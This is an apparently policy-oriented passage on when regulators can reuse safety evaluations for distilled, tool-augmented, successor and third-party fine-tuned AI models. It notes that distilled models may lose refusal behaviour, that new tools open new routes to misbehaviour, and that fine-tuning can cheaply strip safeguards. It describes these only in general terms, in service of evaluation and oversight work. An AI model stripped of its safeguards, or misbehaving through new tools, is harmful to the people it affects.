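A regulator may accept a larger model's test results as evidence about the capabilities of a smaller model distilled from it, if the larger model fell well short of a danger level under strong elicitation and the smaller one learned only from its outputs. The developer should confirm that the smaller model had no other training and run a short test of dangerous skills, since any extra training could undermine the comparison. The developer should also retest refusals, because the smaller model can acquire the larger one's skills without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The regulator should record how far the larger model was from the danger level, what went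 into the smaller one's training, and how the two compared on the short test. If the larger model was dangerous, the regulator can assume the smaller one is too until the developer shows otherwise.

If the weights stay the same but the model gains new tools, findings about what it can do without tools still stand, and so do its earlier successes with tools it still has. Its failures need rechecking wherever a new tool, such as a web browser, could supply what was missing. The regulator should also ask for new tests of safeguards and propensities, because new tools give a model new ways to misbehave. OpenAI's researchers caution against assuming that their success in forecasting misbehaviour extends to sudden changes in what a model can access. In its reasons, the regulator should list the old and new tools and explain why the new ones don't affect each result it keeps. If the original testers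 already used equally good tools, the regulator may be able to keep most of the capability results.

A more capable successor needs the most testing. The regulator may reuse the test methods and provisionally assume that the successor can do anything dangerous its predecessor could. It should not treat the predecessor's failure at a dangerous task as evidence that the successor is safe, and should use the predecessor's rates of misbehaviour only as a first estimate of the successor's. Under the cost rule, a re-test is clearly justified here even if the figures are rough. If p is 30% and the other figures are unchanged, a €2 million re-test has an expected saving of €210 million. If p and L were both ten times too high, the expected saving would be €2.1 million, still more than the cost of the re-test. The regulator should record which dangers it is assuming without a test, which reassuring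 results it has set aside, and what the new tests found.

The last case is an open-weight model that a stranger has fine-tuned. The original evaluation still shows what the original model could do, and the regulator can reasonably assume that the modified version keeps those skills. It cannot assume that the safeguards survived, because fine-tuning can remove them cheaply. It also cannot rely on a finding that the original lacked a dangerous skill to clear the modified version, unless the first testers tried the kind of fine-tuning the stranger used. If a company wants to build a product on the modified model, the regulator can require it to identify the exact weights, disclose what it knows about the extra training, and test the model's safeguards and any skills the training may have improved. The regulator should record what remains unknown about the model's origin and why the new tests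 are enough despite that.

If the stranger has posted the weights online, a re-test may come too late to prevent much harm, because nobody can recall the copies. It could still help others prepare, for example by warning companies about a kind of attack the model makes easier. But a regulator can prevent much more harm before the original developer releases its weights. At that point, the regulator should accept an evaluation as evidence of safety only if the testers tried to remove the safeguards and teach the model dangerous skills, with at least the resources a capable stranger would have.
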